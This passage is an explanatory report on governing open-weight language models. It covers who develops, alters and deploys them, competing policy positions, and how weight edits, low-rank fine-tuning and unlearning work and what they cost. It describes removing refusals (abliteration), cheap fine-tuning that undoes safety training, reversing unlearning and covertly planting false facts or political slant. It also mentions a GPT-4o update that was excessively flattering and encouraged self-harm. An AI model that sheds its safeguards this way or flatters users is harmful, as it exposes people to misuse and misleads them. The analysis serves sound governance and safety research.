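# Cheap edits to open AI models and what they mean for governance

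## Open models and the people who alter them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The best-known examples are large language models, programs that write text in reply to a request. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish open-weight language models in China, and Meta, OpenAI and Amazon have done so in the United States. Software firms train their copies to write better code, for example, and hobbyists remove the tendency to decline requests from theirs. Each altered copy is a variant of the base model, which is the model as its developer released it. Whoever makes a variant can publish it for others to alter again.

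The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so people start from someone else's. A copy of a finished model costs little more than the machine to run it on. Open weights also let a hospital keep patient data on its own premises, or a small language community adapt a model when no large company would do it for them. The same freedom makes the models hard to govern, because the organisations that train a model, change it and offer it to the public may be three separate bodies in three countries, and none of them necessarily knows what the others did.

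### What a release hands over

A language model consists of a fairly small program and a very large file of numbers called weights. The program combines the weights with a numerical version of the user's text to produce a reply. During training, the developer's computers work through huge quantities of text, adjusting the weights slightly at each step until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. Later rounds adjust them again to shape how the model answers people. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them to produce each fragment. A model's medical knowledge and its habit of declining to explain bomb-making are both spread across the weights, so no line in the file states a policy that a reader could look up or delete.

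Most developers of open models publish the weights but not the training data or training code, so a modifier (anyone who alters a base model) gets the trained model without the materials used to make it. Some developers also attach restrictive licences, as Meta did with its Llama models. Journalists and companies often call these models "open source", which is usually too generous. Some projects release more than weights, such as BLOOM, which came with data and code under restrictions on use. Developers of closed models may let outsiders use them only through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the developer's machines.

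A developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI. On 23 October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only through the company's own service, and Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For twelve days Moonshot could have changed the model for every user or switched it off. Once it released the weights, it could do neither to the copies.

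In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI put the previous version back. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, the company's open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to use it, but it could not have replaced the copies they had already downloaded.

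Download sites have some control over access to models. If Hugging Face, the largest of them, takes a model down, casual users will have trouble finding it. But anyone who saved a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. This permanence also benefits honest users. For example, a school that has built its lessons around a downloaded model doesn't have to worry that the developer will withdraw it.

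### From developer to user

Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor launched in March 2026, is a clear example of the chain from developer to modifier. Moonshot, the developer, trained Kimi K2.5 and released the weights. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, the modifier, chose K2.5 after comparing candidate base models on coding knowledge, ability to track a program's state and ability to predict Cursor's own code. Cursor then trained it on a further large body of text, mostly code, and after that by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Cursor scored manner as well as skill, for instance by rewarding a good communication style and penalising the model for drawing up to-do lists and leaving the items unfinished.

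Cursor was also the deployer, the party that puts a model into use for others. Fireworks AI, which runs open models on its own machines for paying customers, provided the platform, so Cursor did not have to download the weights. Moonshot called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

Cursor released Composer 2 under its own name, and the launch announcement did not mention the base model, Kimi. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* credits the discovery to an outside developer, who routed Cursor's traffic through a program on his own machine and found the model's identifier in plain text. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's own staff instead. Moonshot did not object and congratulated Cursor. Cursor's technical report names the base model, but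 at launch users had to rely on someone outside the company to find out what they were using.

The table shows what each party can ordinarily see and control. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer may be modifier, deployer and user at once.

| Role | Can see | Can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Moonshot) | Its own training data and tests; little of what happens to copies | Everything before release; nothing in copies already made |
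| Host (a download site such as Hugging Face) | The files, the uploader's description, download counts | Whether its own site offers the model |
| Modifier (Cursor) | The weights and its own changes; rarely the developer's training data | The weights of its variant |
| Deployer (Cursor) | Requests and answers that pass through its service | Which variant runs, with what instructions and filters, and for whom |
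| User (a programmer) | The answers, and whatever the deployer discloses | Their own requests |

Hosts have less power in practice than their position suggests. Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face and similar sites struggle to find the models that break their rules among so many uploads. Tse and colleagues observe that when a modifier uploads a variant, the developer's restrictions on the original do not reliably carry over.

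The chain is much shorter with a closed model. The developer usually runs the model itself, so every request passes through machines it controls or has contracted for. It can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, cut off an account and repair a fault for everyone at once. But it learns little about what customers do with the answers. Some developers also let customers train a private version of a closed model through the API, which can override the model's safeguards, but the developer keeps control of the altered version and can switch it off.

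Tse and colleagues group the people who use or alter open models by their resources. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on tools and tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can retrain or edit a model on a single powerful computer, professional teams can retrain one in full, and a few actors have resources comparable to those of the model's original developer. The largest models are hard to modify because even running a trillion-parameter model takes substantial hardware. This barrier offers only limited protection, because once a capable team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, an ordinary user can download it.

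### Where behaviour can change

If a bank, a school and a ministry all adopt the same open model, each has four places where it can change the model's behavior.

The simplest way to change a model's behaviour is to give it an instruction at run time. The deployer puts hidden text before the user's input, which might tell a bank's chatbot to discuss only the bank's accounts and cards. The weights don't change, so deleting the text restores the original behaviour.

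A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach the user. The school might use one to block sexual content even if the main model writes it.

In further training, also called fine-tuning, the modifier supplies examples of the behaviour it wants, and training adjusts the weights until the model produces similar answers. The ministry could train its copy on several thousand letters from citizens, each paired with a good reply.

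The last option is to change the weights directly. The modifier works out which weights matter most for a particular fact or behaviour and recalculates them, with little or no conventional training.

A downloaded copy of a model keeps only the changes made by further training or direct edits to its weights. Whoever runs the model controls its instructions and filters. A developer may offer a filter model alongside its release, as Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have done. This is worth doing because it prevents accidents and gives smaller deployers something to build on, but a person with the weights can leave the filter switched off. Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the developer's only safeguard that still applies after release, and it lasts only until somebody trains the model out of it. They therefore want developers to act before publication. Z.AI did so with GLM-5.3, giving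 it first to vetted security partners and then to a wider group through its API, and publishing the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The distinction also matters for inspection. An inspector who downloads the ministry's variant can't see the instructions and filters the ministry has put around it. If the inspector can only question the model through the ministry's website, they can't tell whether an odd answer comes from the weights or from hidden instructions.

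### Four kinds of edit

Changes to the weights also differ in what they are for.

A value edit changes what a model favours, refuses or treats as acceptable. The bank might train its copy to be more cautious about debt and to decline to recommend particular shares.

A knowledge edit replaces a fact in a model with another statement. When parliament raises the pension age, a ministry can update the figure its model gives. The same method could insert a false death toll for a protest. Casper and colleagues also describe proposals in safety research to deliberately give models false information about dangerous procedures, so that anyone who extracts the instructions gets useless ones.

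Unlearning is meant to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. A school may prefer a model that doesn't know how to make explosives to one that knows but refuses to explain, because a persistent pupil can sometimes get a model to answer anyway. After unlearning, the model can still use a document on the subject if someone pastes it into the conversation.

Refusal removal, also called abliteration, changes a model's weights so that it rarely refuses harmful requests. It has legitimate uses. For example, a bank's fraud team might want realistic scam messages for staff training that the original model won't write. But the altered model will usually also comply with much worse requests, from anyone who obtains a copy.

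These names describe purposes, and a modifier can often achieve the same purpose either by further training or by changing the model directly. The purposes can also be hard to tell apart. If the ministry changes its model's answers about a disputed border, its officials may call the change a corrected fact, while people across the border will call it a political value.

### How close open models are to the best closed ones

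Open models now lag closed ones by months. If they were years behind, altering them would matter little, because the most useful and most dangerous abilities would stay behind their developers' controls. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open models on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index built for comparisons over time. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

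The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A bank that insists on an American base model is therefore about three months further behind than one willing to build on a Chinese model. These figures count only models the public can use, and the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. In cybersecurity, where the worry about misuse is most immediate, the lag looks somewhat longer, at six to seven months. Barry made that estimate for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The estimate predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, since Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised it in *The Epoch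 Brief* on 23 October.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats open models' lag behind closed ones as advance notice of when an ability will become available without a closed developer's protections. In July 2026, it estimated the gap in offensive cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since. On three new simulated networks, built to test whether a model can carry out a long attack, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic released in June, though neither completed the institute's hardest network.

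## Four views of what should be done about editable models

If AISI's estimate of the gap is right, within months anyone will be able to download a model with a hacking skill that only closed models have today. People who accept that still disagree about what to do. Some want developers to do much more before they publish weights. Others think the freedom to alter a model is worth protecting and that restricting releases would do little good. OpenAI has proposed giving countries their own versions within limits that it publishes. Two European scholars would put the main duties on whoever alters the model. Most people who hold one of these views also accept parts of another.

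### Act before release

The argument for acting early is that nobody can recall open weights or make their safeguards permanent. Casper and colleagues write that a developer can at best make the safeguards laborious to remove. So a developer that wants to know how people could misuse its model has to find out before releasing the weights.

Ordinary safety tests don't show what a model can do after someone alters it, because they measure the model as the developer built it, refusals included. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own models first. A developer would retrain the model on harmful examples, edit its weights or merge it with other models, and then test what the altered versions can do. OpenAI did some of this with gpt-oss, training versions for biological and cyber misuse and comparing them with other open and closed models.

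Hardly anyone else has reported doing so. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular 2025 release from each of the ten organisations whose models are downloaded most from Hugging Face. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Companies may do more than they document, but outsiders can't evaluate unpublished tests.

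Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was one of the models with nothing to report under any heading. About a year later, in November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI published a full procedure for deciding whether to release a model's weights. Tse and colleagues built it on an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which assumed that developers control their models after launch. The procedure has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process. At each stage they looked for steps that depend on controlling access, monitoring use or withdrawing the model, and replaced them with ones that still work once the weights are public.

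The thresholds matter most. The earlier framework defines red lines, which are outcomes nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats. To judge how close an open release comes to a line, Tse and colleagues look at four things:

- the deployment environment, meaning where people will run the model and under what rules
- the threat source, meaning who or what might cause harm with it
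- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do that makes the harm possible
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

A release crosses the threshold when the danger from environment, threat source and capability together exceeds what society can absorb.

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as crossing the danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Suppose one of each knows equally much about making a pathogen more dangerous. The closed model reaches people through a service that refuses some requests and checks accounts. The open one is available to everybody, including teams able to retrain it, so its developer has to judge it by the most that such a team could get out of it. The threshold can also rise. If every company that makes DNA to order checked its orders, the same knowledge would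 be less dangerous, and a developer might reasonably publish a model that it would once have held back.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to compare a new model with what people can already get, since a model that can do only what cheap tools already do adds little risk. They would give the most intensive testing, with outside audits, to open models that surpass the best closed ones, standard tests to those that match them, and light checks to those well behind. A developer could abuse this by always comparing its latest model with the previous month's open release, so that the difference looks small every time. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by asking developers to review the cumulative trend as well as the change from one release to the next.

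After the evaluation, the developer classifies the model as green, yellow or red. It may publish a green model in full, but only if uncensored or maliciously retrained copies would also pose an acceptable risk. For a yellow model, it can release in stages, limit access to vetted researchers, or offer an API while it evaluates the weights. It suspends the release of a red model. If a model turns out to be red after publication, it falls to hosts, deployers and everyone else to limit the damage.

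GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in stages, illustrates how much depends on that decision. Abliteration.ai now sells access to a version of it as Abliterated Large v2, according to the company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. This doesn't mean the staged release failed, because a developer following the framework should have assumed that someone would remove the refusals and asked whether the result was acceptable. But the framework has no scale for its four dimensions and no formula for combining them. The developer also judges its own product and has a commercial interest in the answer. Tse and colleagues accept that different organisations will reach different conclusions about the same model.

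Most of this debate concerns dangerous skills, but Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, worry about changes that are harder to notice. They imagine someone who trains an open model to summarise news better, plants a few false facts or a political slant at the same time, and uploads the result. The improvement is real, so people have a good reason to use the model. The download site doesn't check whether the uploader has described every change. A user who notices a false statement will probably assume it is an ordinary AI mistake.

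They answer three objections. The first is that knowledge edits can damage a model so badly that nobody would want it. They reply that researchers have since repaired the worst faults in the editing methods. The second is that most people use closed models such as ChatGPT. They reply that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer a model they can run themselves, and that a journalist's mistakes reach readers who never used the model, though they don't estimate how often this happens. The third is that unedited models already contain plenty of bias and falsehood. That is true, but many detection methods look for broad patterns, and a few planted facts may not produce one.

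Youssef and colleagues want hosts or third parties to verify how a published model was made, and developers to build models that resist editing. Their most ambitious idea is a model whose general abilities would suffer if anyone edited it without a private key, which the developer would keep or share with organisations it trusted. They admit that this may be hard to build. With such a model, a ministry that wanted to correct the pension age in its own copy would need the developer's permission.

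Casper and colleagues think a good future includes both open and closed models. They warn that opening some models might enable serious misuse, and that keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power. They want better safeguards partly because open models without them could provoke a backlash, and everyone would then lose the benefits of open models.

### Protect the freedom to modify

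*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues against restricting open weights, and starts from the fact that most countries can't train a leading model and can only use somebody else's. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a study that found public cloud regions (groups of data centres whose computers anyone can rent) in only 39 countries. In 30 of those, customers could rent the chips AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52.

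A country without that equipment can pay for a closed model from abroad or download a smaller open one and adapt it. Prices for using AI have fallen very quickly, but Gomes argues that even a cheap foreign API sends a country's data abroad and leaves somebody else in charge of the model.

People who want tighter release rules accept much of this. Tse and colleagues credit open weights with letting people adapt models to languages, regions and specialised jobs that large companies neglect, and with giving more countries and firms some influence over how AI develops. People can also undo the original developer's political choices. If a company has trained its model to avoid a subject that its government dislikes, someone in another country can train the avoidance out.

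Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves risky activity out of sight, to unofficial tools, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western rules. As evidence, he cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 heads of cybersecurity by the research firm Gartner. In that survey, 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited.

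This shows that people get round restrictions on AI, but not what would happen if developers stopped publishing their most capable models. A smuggler can buy a chip that Nvidia has made, and an employee can visit a website that their employer has banned, but neither can download weights that nobody has released. Gomes argues more convincingly that no single country can contain open models. A Chinese company produced DeepSeek R1, a strong open model, despite American limits on chip exports. The leading open model today, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is also Chinese, so an American ban on open releases would leave it available.

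He also argues that restricting release misses the real weakness, which is that a little fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. In an experiment he cites, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one, on harmful examples. Ten examples were enough to compromise the safeguards, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API. A ban on open weights would therefore still leave closed models vulnerable if their developers let customers fine-tune them.

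The reply is that a closed provider can monitor its customers and withdraw access, which Meta can't do with somebody's copy of Llama 2. This helps only when the provider notices misuse. Tse and colleagues concede that the contrast is less clear in practice than in principle, and Casper and colleagues list detecting customers who disguise harmful training data as an unsolved problem. Closed fine-tuning therefore looks less risky than open fine-tuning, but how much less depends on how well the provider monitors its customers.

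Gomes still wants some limits on modification, and he would build the controls into chips. He thinks software is a poor place for them because people can copy it, as the American government found in the 1990s when it tried to stop strong encryption spreading abroad. New AI chips would contain a tamper-resistant part that could prove what the chip had been doing, and an international body modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. He suggests three initial rules. The hardware would keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size. The most capable models would run only as registered copies on approved hardware. Each chip would report in at regular intervals or lose some of its functions.

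These rules are poorly suited to cheap edits. Gomes criticises European law for relying on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or alter a model, because removing safeguards takes so little of it. A record of training runs above a certain size would miss these edits for the same reason. He also suggests capping the work that unregistered chips can do, but an edit that costs twenty cents would fit under almost any cap. The rule about registered copies would be more effective, but it would make models less open, since a university could no longer copy one freely between machines. Older chips without any of these features would also stay in use for years.

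He concedes that licences and limits on access can reduce real risks, especially where a model has extreme capabilities. His view is therefore closer to that of Tse and colleagues than his title suggests. They ask what could make a dangerous release acceptable, while he focuses on the harm restrictions do and what must accompany any restriction.

People who remove refusals are concerned instead with who decides what a model won't do. In *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a popular Hugging Face tutorial, Labonne (2024) calls the Llama 3 models "heavily censored". He accepts that refusals are crucial for preventing misuse, but objects that they make a model less flexible and responsive. Abliteration.ai makes a commercial version of the argument under the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." It sells to security testers, content moderators, researchers and defence contractors, and offers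 a separate software layer in which each customer sets its own rules and keeps records of use.

This argument has some merit. A team training a filter to recognise threats needs examples of them, and a model that refuses to write threats can't supply any. A company with a reputation to lose may also be a better judge of its own needs than a developer on another continent. But the service's rules and records don't cover somebody who downloads an uncensored model and runs it themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July. It quotes George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, as warning that "now frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Kurtz sells protection against attackers and Abliteration.ai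 sells uncensored models, so both have a commercial interest in the debate.

### Publish the limits and disclose the changes

Like Gomes, OpenAI starts from the shortage of model builders, and it offers to do the adapting itself. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes how the company will produce versions of its models for particular countries. OpenAI says governments consistently ask for AI they can build together with the company, because a system that only knows their language isn't enough. A good local version would also follow local laws and reflect local norms.

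Under this approach, the developer publishes in advance what no version may change, allows other changes, and tells users when a local requirement has altered an answer. OpenAI, for instance, says that local versions of ChatGPT may differ in language and tone but not in the substance or balance of the facts, and that it will mark whatever it adds or leaves out.

The case for published limits is that most local changes to models are harmless and many are useful. A school needs a tutor that follows the national curriculum, and a ministry needs an assistant that knows the national pension rules. A ban on altering models would block these uses along with propaganda. With no rule at all, a government could use the same process for propaganda, and nobody could point to a promise it had broken. Published limits give journalists and researchers a standard to hold developers to.

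Disclosure matters for a related reason. Suppose a country's law requires AI models to leave out part of the history of a coup. A pupil who gets an apparently complete answer has no reason to look further. If the answer comes with a note that the law required an omission, the pupil at least knows that something is missing. The note doesn't supply the missing history, though, and a pupil in a country that blocks foreign websites may have nowhere else to look.

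Another issue is that an American company writes the limits for every country that takes part. It promises an objective point of view, but people on opposite sides of a disputed border will not agree on what an objective map looks like. A government that rejects the company's answer can switch to an open model and write its own limits.

The main gap in this approach is that OpenAI is describing models it runs itself. It can keep its promises because every request passes through its service. A ministry that downloads gpt-oss-120b can change whatever it likes without telling anyone. If the original model disclosed when it left something out, the ministry could train that out too.

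The nearest equivalent for open models comes from Youssef and colleagues, although they prefer stronger measures. They suggest that hosts award an "Edit Declaration Badge" to modifiers who disclose which editing methods they used and which facts they changed, and display models with the badge prominently. The scheme would be voluntary because they recognise how hard it would be to make verification compulsory. Honest modifiers would benefit, but a dishonest one could skip the badge, or declare some harmless edits and omit a harmful one. If users came to trust the badge, an incomplete declaration might deceive them more effectively than having no badge.

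### Put the duties on whoever makes the change

*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) concludes that anyone who changes a model significantly should take on duties for what they changed. A bank that retrains an open model, for example, chooses the training material, knows what the model is for and can test it on the sort of customer who will use it. The developer often won't know that the model has been retrained. Hacker, a legal scholar, and Holweg, a professor of operations management, write about European law, but the basic argument would apply anywhere.

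In their example, an organisation takes a powerful model, trains it on hate speech and offers the result to the public. If the law put duties only on original developers, nobody would have to assess or reduce the danger, because the original developer didn't train the model on hate speech and the organisation that did would have no obligations as a developer.

Hacker and Holweg treat the output of an altered model as the joint product of developer and modifier. They propose separating the two contributions by keeping the original model, running the same tests on both versions and comparing the results. For example, an altered chatbot that assesses car insurance applications might discriminate against certain customers. The developer is at fault if the original does the same, and the modifier is at fault if only the altered version discriminates. Where both contributed, both may have to pay.

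The comparison should be easier with open models than with closed ones, because anyone who knows which model is the original can download it and try it. When Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming Kimi as the base model, its users couldn't have made the comparison until someone identified Kimi.

Hacker and Holweg would make the duties heavier for larger changes and for more serious possible harms. A small training run can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so they would judge a change by its likely consequences as well as by the size of the run. Small firms would have simpler paperwork than large ones but would still be liable for the damage they caused.

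Hacker and Holweg call this scheme "federated" because developers keep some duties. The developer tests the base model in general conditions and documents its known faults, and the modifier tests the altered model in the setting where people will use it. A developer may still be liable if it fails to warn people about known faults or to guard against misuse it could have foreseen. In a passage about models that only write code, Hacker and Holweg go further and argue for dealing with risks at the source, since one developer can usually do it more cheaply than a thousand firms that build on its model. That argument is close to the position of Tse and colleagues.

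The two halves of the argument are compatible when a fault was clearly in the base model or was clearly introduced later. Refusal removal is a harder case because the modifier removed the safeguard, but the developer supplied the dangerous knowledge and could hardly have been surprised that someone removed its protection. Comparing the two versions would implicate only the modifier, because only the altered version gives harmful answers.

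It also matters whether anyone can find the modifier. A bank has an address, a regulator and money to pay damages, but the person behind an anonymous Hugging Face account may have none of these and may live in a country whose courts take no interest. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many hands in several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable. Hacker and Holweg themselves warn that an injured person may find it impossible to prove who was at fault in a long chain of companies. Tse and colleagues treat who is responsible as an open question.

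### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about how much danger is worth accepting to spread power more widely, which is a question of values that no experiment will settle. But the four positions also rest on different beliefs about the following questions of fact.

1. How cheap and precise are the edits, and can a developer build a model that resists them? If resistance adds weeks of work for an attacker, safeguards in the weights are worth a lot. If it adds minutes, testing can tell a developer when to hold a model back but not how to make it safe to publish.

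2. How many altered models are there, and what do people use them for? The 6,500 on Hugging Face might mostly serve security testers and curious hobbyists, or they might not. Their labels don't settle it.

3. Can a modifier erase or falsify knowledge that protects people, such as which medicines are dangerous together, and leave the rest of the model working normally? The fears of Youssef and colleagues depend heavily on the answer.

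4. When internet platforms began hiding material in one country and leaving it visible elsewhere, did the practice stay narrow, and did users find out about it? This is the closest precedent for local versions with disclosure.

5. Do country versions of AI models change only language and manner, or do they also change what people learn about contested subjects?

6. Can an outsider tell what a modifier has changed? If not, nobody can catch a false declaration, and a court will struggle to divide the blame between developer and modifier.

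7. Whom can the law actually hold answerable for an altered model, and does that include modifiers who don't want anyone to find them?

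## How the edits work, what they cost and how far models resist them

A modifier can change several facts in a small open model in a few minutes on one rented machine. It is harder to say whether the edit affects the rest of the model, or whether the developer could have prevented it. Both answers depend on how a model stores its knowledge and habits.

### Concepts as directions

A language model turns each fragment of text it reads into a long list of numbers, and each of its layers (the successive stages of calculation) updates the list. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and picture it as an arrow. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in which the arrow can point. If formal tone is one of these concepts, the reply will be more formal the further the arrow reaches in that direction.

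*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) sets this out as a sum:

v = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + …

Here v is the model's internal activity at some point in the text, each d is the direction of one concept, and each β measures how strongly that concept is present.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how to take a concept out. Suppose the activity is (10, 5) and the direction for formal tone is (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length one. To find how much formality the activity contains, multiply the matching numbers and add the results: 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10. The part of the activity that lies along the formal direction is therefore ten times (0.6, 0.8), or (6, 8). Subtract it:

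(10, 5) − (6, 8) = (4, −3)

Measuring the formality again gives 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so none is left.

Subtracting formality also changes any concept whose direction overlaps with it. If politeness has the direction (1, 0), which partly overlaps with the formal one, it drops from 10 units to 4, so the model becomes ruder as well as more casual. If humour has the direction (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to formality, it stays at 5 units.

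Such overlaps are common in real models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how models fit many concepts into overlapping parts of the same space, and how this affects the search for a concept's direction. Researchers usually estimate a direction by comparing examples that have a quality with examples that don't. If all the formal examples are legal letters, the estimated direction for formality will probably also partly represent legal content.

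It is also uncertain how many concepts work this way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak claim, that some concepts are roughly directions, from a strong one, that nearly all are. This kind of editing is useful even if only the weak claim is true. A modifier could rely on it for any concept only if something closer to the strong claim were true and the concepts' directions overlapped little.

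Whoever runs a model can do the subtraction while the model generates text, without changing its weights. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) treats this as a way of adapting a model that is separate from retraining. To include the change in the file that others download, a modifier has to build it into the weights.

### Changing one fact

A knowledge edit can change as little as one weight matrix, a table of weights that turns one vector into another. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names Steve Jobs as the head of Apple before the edit and Tim Cook after it.

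Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the usual method. It treats certain matrices as a kind of memory. One vector, the key, stands for the subject of the question, which here is Apple. The matrix turns the key into another vector, the value, and later layers turn the value into an answer. The modifier finds a matrix that strongly affects the answer, works out which value would produce "Tim Cook", and changes the matrix so that Apple's key leads to it. In its simplest form, the change to the matrix W for one fact is:

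Δ = r kᵀ (k kᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

The new matrix is W + Δ. The key for Apple is k, and r is the difference between the value the modifier wants and the value the matrix gives now. K₀ holds the keys for other things the model should still know. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and the raised −1 is the matrix version of dividing. The first part, r kᵀ, moves Apple's value towards the new answer, and the part in brackets limits how much this disturbs everything else.

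For example, suppose vectors have two numbers, Apple's key is (1, 0), and the only other key to protect is (0, 1). The matrix turns Apple's key into (2, 0), which leads to Steve Jobs, whereas (2, 3) would lead to Tim Cook. The gap is (0, 3), so the formula adds 3 to one entry in the matrix, and Apple's key now produces (2, 3). The other key doesn't use that entry, so its value stays the same.

This works perfectly only because the example has so few keys. A real model usually has far more keys to protect than there are numbers in each key, and no change can satisfy them all. The formula then compromises by moving Apple's value most of the way and many other values slightly. Liu and colleagues include two settings that control how much weight goes to changing Apple's value and how much to preserving the others.

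### Retraining and unlearning

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model, so it needs a lot of memory. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) needs less. The modifier leaves the original matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices, whose product is a correction to add to it. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million weights. If one thin matrix is 1,000 by 5 and the other is 5 by 1,000, the modifier has only 10,000 numbers to train, or 1% as many. The correction is as large as the original matrix, but it can change the output in only five independent directions. That is often enough for a consistent change such as a new writing style. Afterwards, the modifier can add the correction to the original weights and publish the result as an ordinary model.

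Unlearning uses much the same methods to make a model worse at something. The simplest kind runs training in reverse on text about the unwanted subject, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Another kind, representation misdirection, trains the model so that its internal activity becomes close to random on text about that subject but stays close to the original on other text. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, used it to try to remove the programming language Perl from a model with eight billion weights. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, chose Perl as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. Some of their runs took 1,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples.

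A filter, by contrast, leaves the model's knowledge in place and isn't part of the weights. Unlearning stays in the weights when somebody copies them and can't simply be switched off, but a modifier can train the model to do the forgotten thing again. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

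### What the edits cost

The table compares what each change requires. The figures for fine-tuning and knowledge edits come from a 2025 comparison by Youssef and colleagues, and those for unlearning come from Proud and Fram's 2026 experiments.

| Change | Data | Weights changed or added |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Thousands of examples | All of them |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | Hundreds of examples | Adds about 1% |
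| Knowledge edit | Often one example for each fact | Up to about 1% when editing a single matrix; a few per cent with some other methods |
| Unlearning | Text on the unwanted subject, plus text on whatever the model should keep | Parts of one layer, or of every layer |
| Filter | Rules, or examples of what to block | None |

Knowledge edits are also fast. Youssef and colleagues report that one method took less than seven seconds to change ten facts in a model with seven billion weights, though it first required training a second network to calculate the changes. A method without that preparation took almost 170 seconds, which would cost about 19 cents if a suitable chip rents for $4 an hour. Youssef and colleagues also note that free software libraries come with worked examples, so a user needs only limited programming skill.

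Longer retraining is still affordable. In one 2025 experiment, researchers retrained a model with 6.9 billion weights on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word). The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $136 at the same assumed price. The largest open models have more than a hundred times as many weights and need far more expensive machines. Modifiers can also remove refusals cheaply.

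These prices exclude the work of choosing the data and checking the result. A ministry that changes the pension age in its model for 19 cents would still have to pay somebody to check whether the model now gives the wrong age for a widow's pension. Checking is most of the work in unlearning, because the modifier has to test both what the model has lost and what it was supposed to keep.

### Whether an edit changes only its target

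In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested whether removing a model's refusals leaves it otherwise the same, as people who publish such models often claim when they call the change surgical. The test, done in July, used a task that gave the models nothing to refuse. He compared Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with versions of each from which the same outside publisher had removed the refusals.

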